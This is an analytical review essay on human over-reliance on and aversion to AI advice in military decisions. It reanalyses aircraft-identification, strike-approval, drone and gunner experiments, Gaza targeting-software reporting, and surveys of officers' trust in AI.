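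Doing well on the practice pictures made people less willing to change their answers. Participants who got every practice picture wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time when the advice came from AI, while those with perfect scores switched 18 percent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence. That seems fair for this sample, because the scores were only slightly more spread out than coin tosses would produce. Many people with high scores had probably been lucky, but they still received feedback that they were good at the task.

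These high scorers also showed something close to algorithm aversion, a preference for a human source. They followed the well-tested analyst about 24 percent of the time, the same as low scorers, but followed the well-tested AI only about 20 percent of the time and the AI still in testing 16 percent. The human and the AI were described the same way and were equally accurate. The difference is small, but it suggests that people who feel competent discount a machine's advice more than a trained colleague's.

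### The same task at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn had argued that the public could stand in for junior military personnel on this task. In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Before receiving any advice, the cadets identified 77 percent of the practice pictures correctly, compared with 52 percent for the matched public. This gap alone is a reason to doubt that the public can represent military operators, even on a simple task that takes a few minutes to learn. It also means the cadets had more accuracy to lose by following the advice. Always deferring to an adviser who is right half the time would lower the cadets' accuracy by 27 percentage points and the public's by only 2.

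Cadets also changed their answers less often, at a little over half the public's rate. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin give the overall rates as 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public in their summary statistics, but as 6.5 and 11.6 percent where they compare the kinds of advice.

The description of testing affected the cadets far more than it affected the matched public. Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. The public's rates were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Both groups responded similarly to human and AI advisers. Cadets, for example, switched in 6.5 percent of rounds with AI advice and 6.1 percent with human advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin count the cadets' greater confidence in well-tested advisers, whether human or AI, as good calibration. It probably is as a general habit, because well-tested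 systems usually perform better. In this experiment, however, the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the habit could not improve the cadets' answers.

### One kind of error, two percentages

To count mistakes, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin used the easier rounds with AI advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 percent. Later in the same paper, a regression puts the rates for this error at 8.3 and 18.2 percent. The counts explain the difference:

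| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| **Rounds counted** | 1,592 | 516 |
| **Followed wrong advice** | 143 | 20 |
| **Share of all rounds counted** | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| **Rounds with wrong advice (about half)** | 796 | 258 |
| **Share of rounds with wrong advice** | 18% | 8% |

The lower percentages are errors as a share of all rounds, while the regression uses only rounds with wrong advice, so its percentages are about twice as high. The regression percentages do not exactly match the bottom row because the regression adjusts for differences between the groups and leaves out some participants, probably those with missing answers. The cadets made only 20 errors, so their rate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.4 to 12.1 percent, compared with 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public.

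The higher figures are more useful for judging a crew because they estimate how often a person will follow the software when it is wrong. The number of accidents also depends on how often the software is wrong. If it misidentified one aircraft in 20 instead of one in two, operators who followed 8.3 percent of its errors would be misled about four times in every thousand decisions, and those who followed 18.2 percent about nine times. These numbers could be too low, since people may check less when software is nearly always right.

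### Whether keeping a first answer is aversion

Cadets and the public hardly differed in algorithm aversion. By the published count, cadets rejected correct advice 229 times (44.4 percent) and the public did so 718 times (45.1 percent). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever protects cadets from following bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice.

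The conclusion depends on who is included in those counts. Since about half the advice was right, roughly 796 members of the public and 258 cadets received correct advice, and 718 and 229 of them, respectively, kept their initial answers. Taken literally, these figures mean that both groups rejected about nine out of ten correct recommendations.

That seems too high, possibly because the analysis appears to include nearly every easier round with AI advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Those should be only about half of the easier rounds with AI advice, because the advice was right or wrong at random. But 702 people played five easier rounds each, for a total of 3,510, and AI gave the advice in four of the nine conditions, which leaves about 1,560 rounds. The same calculation for 236 cadets gives about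 524. The analysis includes close to those numbers, with 1,592 rounds for the first group and 516 for the cadets.

If so, many of the people counted as averse had answered correctly, learned that the AI agreed and left their answer alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to measure reliance, describes an approach that avoids this problem by not scoring rounds in which the advice matches the first answer. In that approach, keeping a wrong answer against correct advice counts as "incorrect self-reliance". This term fits better than "aversion" because it describes what the person did without assuming why.

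Including the rounds with agreement would also make the two groups look more alike than they are. If few people in either group change their answers, both rates will be just below 50 percent, the share of rounds with correct advice. Cadets probably gave more correct first answers, so more of their 229 cases would be harmless. They may therefore have accepted useful corrections more readily than the public did, but the published percentages are not enough to show whether they did.

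The finding about wrong advice is less vulnerable. A response counted as automation bias only if the participant switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one. Cadets probably started with more correct answers, yet they made this switch less often. If the totals include rounds with agreement, the real gap between the groups is likely wider than reported.

The cadets took advice from human analysts just as rarely as from AI, so a person who keeps a wrong answer despite correct advice may not distrust algorithms in particular. Like the national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' forecasting experiment, the cadets seem to have preferred their own judgement to anyone else's. Better evidence about the software might reduce distrust of it, but an overconfident operator also needs evidence about their own mistakes.

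### What could explain the cadets' results

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful. The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* goes further, but the study compared two existing groups rather than testing people before and after training. A test of training would randomly assign some cadets to a course on automation bias and compare them with cadets who had not yet taken it.

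Knowledge of AI does not explain the difference well. The cadets had an average background score of 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the matched public, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that this puts them further along the curve toward accurate calibration. But in the fitted curve from the earlier study, switching peaks at a score of about 0.42. The new scores give more weight to the quiz and count degrees in science and engineering. With the original weights, the cadets' average would be about 0.39, still just below the peak. The curve therefore predicts that cadets would switch about as often as the public or slightly more, but they switched much less. In the regression on wrong advice, AI background had no detectable effect once the model included whether a person was a cadet.

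Skill at the task is a more obvious explanation, because someone who can see that an aircraft is friendly does not need to defer. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60 percent lower than the public's in a regression that controls for practice scores, trust in AI, age and sex. Practice scores on five pictures measure skill only roughly, however, so controlling for them probably removes only part of its effect. Effort may also matter, since cadets may have paid more attention to questions about identifying enemy aircraft than people filling in an online survey did.

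The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets attended an American military academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries, and the regression does not control for country. Of the cadets, 72 percent were men, compared with 43 percent of the public, and 59 percent had studied science or engineering, compared with 36 percent of the public. West Point also selects its students, and applicants who are careful, competitive and good at following a guide may be less prone to automation bias before training begins.

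The three-year gap between the surveys is another problem, because the public answered before the release of ChatGPT and the cadets answered after it. About 14 percent of cadets got both quiz questions right, compared with 0.3 percent of the full public sample in 2022. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin defend the comparison, arguing that recognizing an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. But they also attribute some of the cadets' higher background scores to the spread of AI tools since 2022. A public sample from 2025 might have responded differently to advice from an algorithm.

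The results may not extend to other soldiers. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", though he thinks it shows what training could achieve. Experienced operators could do better than cadets because they have seen systems fail, or worse because they have seen them work for years. The experiment also left out errors of omission, and participants worked alone. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note that standard procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and then even a careful operator might follow bad advice.

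Neither study varied the stakes, so the results cannot show whether people defer less when more lives depend on the answer. The effect of difficulty is still relevant because combat often makes aircraft harder to identify and errors more serious at the same time. If operators rely on software more when they cannot see clearly, their reliance could increase in the most dangerous situations, even if the danger itself makes them warier of it.

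## Experiments in which people approve or reject a strike on AI advice

Participants in the aircraft identification task only had to name the aircraft. In three other research programmes, participants decided whether to attack, and the results conflict. Israeli military personnel approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from a machine. American students and online volunteers reversed most of their decisions about killing when a robot disagreed with them. Australian officer cadets performed about equally well whether the AI labels on their screen were right, wrong or missing.

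### A replica of an Israeli targeting system

*Black Box Warfare*, which Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica targeting system. An earlier project description by Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, did not predict the direction of the result. Personnel might defer to a machine because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because they worry about the machine's limits and about who answers for its errors.

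Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Neither his summary nor the paper's abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), gives the size of the difference. It can't be inferred from the number of participants either, because with about a thousand people in each experiment, even a gap of six or seven percentage points can be statistically significant.

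The two summaries also give no accuracy rate for the system or for the officers, so lower approval cannot count as an error.

Shereshevsky adds that the experiments found no evidence of automation bias. But comparing approval rates for two sources would reveal automation bias only if people approved more of the machine's recommendations than the human's. It would not identify people who approve too many strikes whichever source recommends them. Suppose that 60 of every 100 recommendations from each source are sound, and that personnel approve 90 of the officers' recommendations and 80 of the system's. By this measure the personnel are averse to the algorithm, yet at least 20 of the 80 strikes they approve on its advice are unsound.

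### Why the gap might widen with collateral damage

The effect of collateral damage is probably the most direct military evidence that people become warier of AI as the stakes rise, because the experiments compared advice from humans and machines on equally harmful strikes. But the same pattern could appear even if trust did not fall.

Suppose an officer approves a strike when pV is greater than H. Here p is how likely the officer thinks it is that the target is genuine, V is the military value of hitting a genuine target, and H is the expected harm to civilians, measured on the same scale as V. The law of armed conflict calls for a similar weighing, because it prohibits civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Under this rule, the officer approves whenever p is greater than H/V. If the officer puts p at 0.9 for reports from human analysts and at 0.8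 for reports from the system, the decisions are as follows:

| Civilian harm relative to military value (H/V) | Human report (p = 0.9) | System report (p = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| **0.30** | Approve | Approve |
| **0.85** | Approve | Reject |
| **0.95** | Reject | Reject |

The officer trusts the system equally in all three rows, but the source changes the decision only in the middle one. The wider gap at high collateral damage could therefore come from participants who trusted the machine less by the same small amount at every level of collateral damage. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking participants how likely each target is to be genuine. If higher stakes reduce trust, the estimates for the machine's targets should fall as expected civilian deaths rise. The answer matters to armed forces because test results might remove a small, constant doubt about accuracy but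 do little to reduce a reluctance that grows with the number of civilians at risk.

Participants may also have felt that machines should not weigh civilian lives. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers on ethical decisions in the military, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another accepted that the system's suggestion was probably based on good information but did not completely trust its moral reasoning. None of the people with the robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, although people do not always notice what has influenced them. The wider gap at high collateral damage may therefore reflect moral conviction rather than fear of a serious error. Moral conviction predicted a preference for humans in the civilian allocation decisions.

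### Explanations as a remedy

"Explainable AI" features show users what a system's output is based on. Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the human and machine sources. According to the abstract, explainable features only reduced aversion, a weaker claim, and also led to more thoughtful evaluations of the system's recommendations. A reader who summarized the paper under Schneier's post wrote that both experiments compared AI with human analysts and that the second added three pieces of source data to the strike scenarios.

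If that summary is right, the evidence that explanations narrow the gap comes from comparing two experiments, not from randomly giving explanations to some participants in a single one. Any other difference between the experiments, such as who took part, could have contributed to the narrowing. The effect on the number of attacks is also unclear. Participants may approve more of the strikes the machine recommends, which would lead to more attacks, or fewer of the strikes officers recommend once they see how weak the evidence is, which would lead to fewer.

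Closing the gap also does not show that trust became better calibrated. A good explanation should lead people to accept more sound recommendations and fewer unsound ones. An explanation that made them accept more of both would reduce aversion but increase automation bias. Another reader of Schneier's post objected that an analyst may see the inputs without knowing what the system has withheld. True facts in favor of a strike can mislead the analyst if the system leaves out one that counts against it.

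Still, detailed evidence might make the source matter less, because people who can examine the evidence have less need to judge its source. The American experiments gave people almost nothing to examine, while the Australian one let them watch the target themselves.

### Decisions to kill on a robot's random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that simulated drone warfare. Participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants tried to recall which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then gave its opinion, participants answered again, and they either fired a missile or withdrew. They did this 12 times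 and never learned whether they had been right.

The robot could not analyse pictures. It agreed with the participant's first answer in half of the rounds and disagreed in the other half, whether or not that answer was right. In its introduction it claimed to be programmed for this kind of image, but it also said that it could make mistakes and that the final decisions were the participant's. It agreed with every participant in the practice round, which may have made a good first impression.

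To make the stakes feel real, Holbrook and colleagues showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. They also explained that enemies left alive would go on to kill civilians, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice. These were the results:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 135 university students | 423 American adults online |
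| **First answers that were correct** | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| **Changed identification after the robot agreed** | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| **Changed identification after the robot disagreed** | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| **Reversed decision to kill or spare after the robot disagreed** | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| **Correct identifications after the robot disagreed** | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The figures from the first experiment imply that when the robot disagreed, participants changed about 53 percent of their correct answers and 72 percent of their incorrect ones, so they had some sense of when they were wrong. But because most of their first answers were right, about two out of every three changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

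The figures for the second experiment are less consistent. Holbrook and colleagues report that participants again held on more firmly to correct answers. But changing 67 percent of answers at random would have left participants about 45 percent correct, more than the reported 41 percent. This may be because first answers were more accurate than average in the rounds where the robot disagreed, but the direction of the result is not in doubt.

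These reversal rates look much higher than the 23 percent switching rate in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task, partly because Horowitz and Kahn counted every round with advice, including rounds in which the adviser agreed. By that count, Holbrook and colleagues' participants changed their identifications in about 30 and 35 percent of rounds. They still deferred more than the public did in the aircraft task, even though their unaided answers were more accurate.

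The robot's appearance had little effect on how much it influenced participants. In the first experiment, a life-size robot in the room influenced people no more than a projection of the same robot on a wall. In the second, participants changed their identifications in 67.9 percent of disagreements with an expressive humanoid and in 65.1 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its verdict as text. The talking robots objected again before the missile decision if participants had overruled them, but the text-only result suggests that this social pressure was not the main reason people deferred.

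Participants' opinion of the robot's ability mattered more. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 on a scale from 1 to 5 and their own at 2.85, and those who rated the robot higher relative to themselves reversed more decisions. Initial confidence also mattered. In the first experiment, when the robot disagreed, people who kept their answer had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. Deferring when unsure was reasonable in itself, as it was in the aircraft task, but participants were mistaken to believe the robot was competent without any record of its performance.

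Holbrook and colleagues did not run a low-stakes version, so they cannot show whether the prospect of killing children made participants more or less deferential. It did affect which advice they took. The odds of reversing a decision about lethal force were about twice as high when participants had first identified the target as an enemy as when they had first identified an ally, so they were more easily persuaded to call off a strike than to launch one. The Israeli participants' reluctance to approve the machine's most destructive strikes is consistent with this.

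To reduce over-reliance, Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive advice, or showing the advice only on request. Similar measures worked in a civilian task about planning healthy meals. But most participants in the drone task gave up their answer even though they had committed to it before the robot spoke, so deliberation may help only when people have information to weigh.

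### AI labels on a gunner's screen

The Australian evidence comes from one experiment in 2024 with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, only 10 of whom had ever operated a remote weapon. Two papers describe it: *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) and *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

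Each cadet played a gunner using a remotely controlled weapon to cover colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each of 12 video clips, about 20 seconds long, a stranger appeared near a friendly soldier and pulled out a rifle, a gun, a camera or a phone. Cadets clicked to shoot or let the clip run to its end. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, so the correct decision was to shoot only the people with weapons.

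Some clips carried labels in the style of Athena AI, a commercial product that draws boxes around objects in a video and names them. The labels were correct in a third of the clip versions, incorrect in another third and absent from the rest. They made no detectable difference to the first 54 cadets. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it for the other 27. The labels again had no statistically significant effect:

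| Share of decisions that were correct | Correct label | No label | Incorrect label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear footage (54 cadets)** | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| **Blurred footage (27 cadets)** | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues present these percentages as results for the clips with the rifle and camera, but the percentages average to each round's overall accuracy, so they probably cover all the clips. If so, the surprising finding that people made more correct decisions with incorrect labels than with correct ones in the blurred round amounts to a difference of about 3 decisions out of 108. By a rough calculation, the data from the clear round are compatible with correct labels producing anywhere from 5 percentage points fewer correct decisions than incorrect labels to 11 points more. For the blurred round, the range is from 15 points fewer to 9 points more.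 The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of label correctness but not a modest one.

#### Shooting people who held a camera

The cadets made enough errors that they could have used help. According to the fitted model, when cadets saw a person in military clothing with an incorrect label in clear footage, they made the correct decision 94 percent of the time if the person held a rifle, but only 32 percent of the time if the person held a camera. They would therefore shoot about two out of three such people with cameras, and four out of five in blurred footage. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute these errors to the camera's unusual shape.

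Elsewhere they conclude the opposite, that cadets hesitated to shoot. They cite accuracy of 96.1 percent when the right decision was to hold fire and 68.9 percent when it was to shoot. If half of the clips called for each decision, those figures would average 82.5 percent, but overall accuracy in that round was 77.6 percent. The figures do fit if they mean that 96.1 percent of the cadets' decisions to hold fire were right, as were 68.9 percent of their decisions to shoot. On that reading, which also agrees with the fitted model, the cadets fired too readily.

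Most cadets felt sure of their decisions even when they were wrong, and more so with blurred footage than with clear. That may be why correct labels did not stop them from shooting people who had cameras. In the drone task, people deferred to the AI when they felt unsure, so those who are wrong but certain are the least inclined to use good advice, though they could gain the most from it.

#### Whether the cadets were right to ignore the labels

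Dobos and colleagues suggest that the briefing made the cadets sceptical by warning them that labels could be wrong. The warning cannot be the whole explanation, because the robot in the drone task also described itself as fallible and people followed it anyway. Unlike the drone participants, the cadets could catch the AI's mistakes. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first error, much as forecasters in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments lost confidence in a model after seeing it err.

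The cadets' loss of trust was reasonable in this case. Half of the labels were wrong, so they were no help in deciding whether to fire, and ignoring them was a sign of calibrated trust rather than algorithm aversion. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments use labels that are right 80 percent of the time. If cadets saw the labels' record and still ignored them, the case that they relied on AI too little would be stronger.

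The cadets' accounts of how the labels affected them do not match their results. With clear footage and correct labels, 51.8 percent of responses reported no effect from the label. With blurred footage, more cadets reported an effect, most often that correct labels helped (37.7 percent) and incorrect labels hurt (45.2 percent). Their accuracy showed no such pattern. They may have noticed the labels, and even felt confused by them, but still based their decisions on the footage.

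### Which differences between the experiments could matter

The three designs differ in almost every respect:

| | *Black Box Warfare* | Holbrook and colleagues | Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | 558 American students and online volunteers | 81 Australian officer cadets |
| **What the AI provided** | Intelligence for a proposed strike | An opinion on whether the target was an enemy | Names of objects in a video |
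| **Answer before seeing the advice** | No | Yes | No |
| **Evidence of participants' own** | Only what the source supplied | A symbol shown for 0.65 seconds | About 20 seconds of video |
| **Accuracy of the AI** | Not given in the summaries | Right half the time | Right half the time |
| **Human adviser for comparison** | Yes | No | No |
| **Stakes** | Varied by collateral damage | Always the same | Always the same |

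The American and Australian results can be compared because the AI was right half the time in both experiments. In the first drone experiment, final identifications were correct about 91 percent of the time when the robot's advice was right and about 34 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the cadets with clear footage, the figures were 79 and 76 percent. The difference between these gaps, about 57 points and 3 points, is too large to be chance.

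The most likely explanation is that the two groups had different evidence. The drone participants relied on a fading memory of a symbol, while the cadets watched a person walk into view and raise an object. In the drone experiments, less confident participants also gave way to the AI's advice more often. The blurred footage should have tested this explanation, but it did not make the cadets feel less certain, and they still made the right decision about nine times in ten when the stranger held a gun or a phone. The test was also too small, with only 27 cadets.

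Training may also explain the difference. The cadets had practised shooting scenarios, and almost half had completed a course in military ethics, whereas the drone participants had no relevant expertise. In the aircraft task, West Point cadets likewise changed their answers less often than the public. Nobody has given the drone task to soldiers or the gunner task to civilians, so the effect of training cannot be separated from the effect of the evidence.

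The drone participants deferred to the AI the most, even though they answered before seeing its advice, which could have made them stubborn because they had a position to defend. Whether people answer before the advice does affect what researchers can measure. When a drone participant changed an answer, the robot was almost certainly the reason. The cadets and the Israeli personnel gave a single answer, so the AI's influence on them shows up only in averages across people or clips.

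The Israeli result conflicts with the others less than it appears to. Its participants preferred human officers to a machine, but the other two experiments had no human adviser. Participants in the drone experiment might have followed a human partner even more often than they followed the robot. If so, they would have shown aversion to AI by the Israeli measure, despite relying on the robot too much by the drone experiment's measure.

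The consequences of refusing also differed. In the drone task, sparing an enemy led to civilian deaths, so doubting the robot was not a reason to hold fire. Israeli participants who doubted the system could reject the strike, and the harm from a missed target is less vivid than a figure for collateral damage. People who are unsure may follow a machine when they have to choose between two dangerous actions and reject its advice when doing nothing seems safe. An experiment could test this by keeping the same strikes and varying the harm a surviving target would do.

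### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Press reports about the war in Gaza describe Israeli personnel who behaved very differently from the participants in the experiment. According to Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, the Lavender software reportedly scores every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a Hamas militant. A second program, Where's Daddy, alerts soldiers when a suspected militant has returned home, and a third, Gospel, identifies houses that militants use. *+972 Magazine* revealed the systems, and the Israeli military responded that the magazine had exaggerated their role and impact.

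A reader of Schneier's post quoted a passage from *Black Box Warfare* saying that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war, and that many operators reportedly trusted it so much that they approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The reader found it odd that *Black Box Warfare* itself repeats these reports. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, calls the reporting on the short reviews politically contested.

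The Israeli military denies that it has handed targeting decisions to AI. In September 2026, after the release of *NAZA*, a film critical of the military's conduct, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reported that trained air force and legal officials take part in targeting decisions. The article also reported that the air force had redirected missiles in flight when civilians appeared near a target. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* likewise states that military lawyers must approve every target, whether a person or a machine proposed it, even if there are hundreds in a day.

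Both accounts could be true, because the military's reply concerns who makes the decision and the press reports concern how carefully they make it. A trained officer can approve a target in 20 seconds. The press reports rest largely on testimony, and "as little as 20 seconds" describes the shortest reviews, not typical ones. The military has an obvious interest in the outcome. Neither account establishes how long reviews usually took or how often officers rejected a target.

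#### Quick approval without high trust

Even if the reports are accurate, they would not show that operators trusted Lavender as firmly as the drone participants trusted their robot. The operators may have approved targets quickly because of their workload. Reviewing 37,000 targets takes about 200 hours at 20 seconds each and more than 6,000 hours at 10 minutes each, so operators under orders to get through such a list would have to be quick whether or not they trusted the system. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. In a different context, Israeli officials told The Jerusalem Post that more mistakes can happen in operations such as the June 2024 rescue of the hostage Noa Argamani, because people have less time to take in the whole battlefield.

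Officers may also knowingly accept a high rate of error. A former British officer with Israeli military connections told The National for *Data-driven deaths* (2025) that Israeli target officers were content to strike at a probability of about 80 percent. He said they might require 95 percent for a low-value target but as little as 60 percent for a high-value one. If those probabilities are accurate, 4 in 10 strikes at the lowest threshold would hit the wrong target. An officer who understands this and still approves the strike does not have automation bias, because they are not overestimating the system. This matches the rule in the worked example above, where officers require a lower probability for a more valuable target.

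Rules can also set the acceptable number of civilian deaths before an operator sees the target. A former legal adviser to the Israeli military told the NZ Herald that in 2014 the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level target. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organization that collects soldiers' testimony, puts the figure in the Gaza war at about 15 for a low-level Hamas member and far higher for senior ones. The military says its assessments follow the law, and The Jerusalem Post reports that such formulas never lead to automatic approval. Even so, a soldier who would hesitate over 15 deaths in an experiment may hesitate less when superiors have already declared that number acceptable.

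The experiment differed from the war in other ways that could have lowered approvals. Participants knew that researchers would look at their answers, and they may have heard about the controversy over Lavender. Emotions were probably stronger in the war. According to a reader's summary of the paper, participants with more vengeful feelings toward the adversary approved more strikes, and such feelings were presumably strong in the weeks after the Hamas attack of October 2023. These differences between the experiment and Gaza do not make the result wrong, because the experiment measured how the source of intelligence affects approval when other things are equal.

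Even if officers are averse to AI advice, their aversion might do little to limit the number of attacks. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If officers approved 90 percent of the human-led process's targets and only 50 percent of the AI system's, they would authorize 90 strikes with human intelligence and about 9,000 with AI.

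## Surveys of military officers, cadets and software engineers

Senior officers influence whether the armed forces use AI to advise on strikes, and the engineers who build the software can refuse to work on it. Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, ran what he describes as the first experiments on military trust in AI. In October 2023, he surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College.

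### How the conjoint survey worked

Each officer read about a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI technology against a peer adversary. The scenario listed nine features of the technology, each chosen at random, and the officer rated their trust in the technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Each officer rated nine scenarios, each with a new combination of features. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Lushenko reports that nearly 100 officers gave usable responses, producing over 800 observations.

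Because the features were combined at random, the effect of each can be estimated separately. For example, scenarios describing a system with moderate precision were, on average, like those describing one with maximum precision in every other respect. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 is neutral. Trust averaged 0.59 for moderate precision and 0.70 for maximum precision, so the extra precision raised trust by an estimated 0.11, or a little under half a point on the original five-point scale.

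Nine ratings from one officer contain less information than one rating from each of nine officers, because an officer who dislikes all AI will rate every scenario low. Lushenko allowed for this when he calculated the margins of error. He also showed officers one scenario twice, before and after the other nine, and their two answers agreed 87 percent of the time.

### What raised and lowered officers' trust

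These are the main estimates from Lushenko's 2026 article:

| Feature | Versions compared | Change in trust (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilian deaths** | 0–2 → highest number | −0.31 |
| **Precision** | Moderate → maximum | +0.11 |
| **Autonomy** | Shared human and machine control → full autonomy | −0.09 |
| **Regulation** | None → international | +0.09 |
| **Purpose** | Strikes → intelligence collection | +0.07 |
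| **Purpose** | Strikes → protection | +0.05 |
| **Contribution to the mission** | Medium → high | +0.05 |
| **Platform** | Air → ground or space | No clear effect |
| **Other users** | Saudi Arabia → China, Russia, France, Turkey or Israel | No clear effect |

Most of the average trust scores Lushenko reports lie between 0.58 and 0.70, on the trusting side of neutral, although he stresses that officers are sceptical of AI. The exception is a system whose use led to the most civilian deaths, for which trust averaged 0.47. More than 20 to 22 such deaths lowered trust however much the system contributed to the mission. One officer would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers.

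A system's purpose measures stakes more cleanly than the death toll, which also depends on how well the system works. Strikes kill people and intelligence collection does not do so directly, yet purpose affected officers' trust less than precision did. Lethal use alone therefore did not turn officers against AI, but lethal use without human control did, as combining strikes with full autonomy lowered trust by 0.12. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 percent from any strike system "without a human to hold accountable", which treats precision as a partial substitute for supervision. Another said they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those that shared control between human and machine, so they did not simply want as little AI as possible.

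The officers' trust averaged 0.67 with international oversight and 0.66 with American oversight, a difference that is not statistically significant. They wanted some regulation, but the estimates do not show that they cared who provided it, even though Lushenko particularly emphasizes international regulation.

The smaller effects are less certain. Lushenko counts a result as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.10, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05, and the nine features allow more than 20 comparisons. If none of the features mattered, about two of the comparisons would pass by chance. Chance is very unlikely to explain the effects of civilian deaths, precision and autonomy (p < 0.001), but it could explain the effect of protection. It could also explain the finding that officers who favored congressional approval for AI trusted it more (p < 0.10), which rests on differences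 between fewer than 100 people.

Random combinations also made some scenarios less realistic. Some officers had to rate systems that caused many civilian deaths even though they relayed communications. Lushenko acknowledges the problem, but argues that military planners also have to work with incomplete and uncertain information.

### Battlefield systems and strategic decisions

Lushenko has used what is almost certainly a single survey as evidence about two levels of war. His Modern War Institute article and a version for the Brookings Institution, *Trust but verify* (2024), cover trust in AI on the battlefield, while his 2026 article covers trust in AI for strategic deliberations. The battlefield and strategic articles describe the same survey month, colleges and features, and quote the same comments from officers. Their results agree because they come from the same answers, so comparing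 them cannot show whether trust falls as decisions become more important.

The scenario also fits battlefield use better than high-level decision-making. Officers read about a technology on the ground, in the air or in space that carried out tasks such as strikes and intelligence collection. None read about AI advising a president or a general staff. Lushenko argues that the results should apply at every level because senior officers are responsible for connecting tactical operations to strategic goals. He suggests that researchers who doubt this add scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

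A separate experiment did vary the level of decision. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reports a survey at the same two colleges in the same month. Officers read about AI for either tactical or strategic decisions, supervised by either humans or machines, and rated both their trust in it and their support for it. A baseline group read a version that specified neither the level nor the supervision. Lushenko uses these names for the four combinations:

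| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Tactical decisions** | Centaur warfare | Minotaur warfare |
| **Strategic decisions** | Mosaic warfare | Singleton warfare |

In minotaur warfare, machines direct the humans who fight. The term refers to the minotaur's bull's head on a man's body, in contrast to the centaur, which is human above the waist and horse below it.

Officers' trust was lowest for strategic AI under machine oversight, at 18.8 percent below the baseline, compared with 10.5 percent below for strategic AI under human oversight. Both averages differed significantly from the baseline, but in a second analysis, which used the average change in the probability of trust, only the result for machine oversight was significant. Support for strategic AI under machine oversight was also low, at 18.3 percent below the baseline, but officers supported tactical AI under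 machine oversight more than any other combination.

This is the closest to a direct test of how decision level affects senior officers' views of AI, and it suggests that the effect depends on who is in control. Officers were much less willing to support AI for strategy than for combat when machines were in charge, but trust fell by less when humans supervised the strategic system. The evidence does not establish a steady decline in trust from combat to strategy. The results are also probably imprecise. The conjoint survey drew fewer than 100 usable responses from the same colleges, and a similar sample split among five groups would leave about 20 officers in each.

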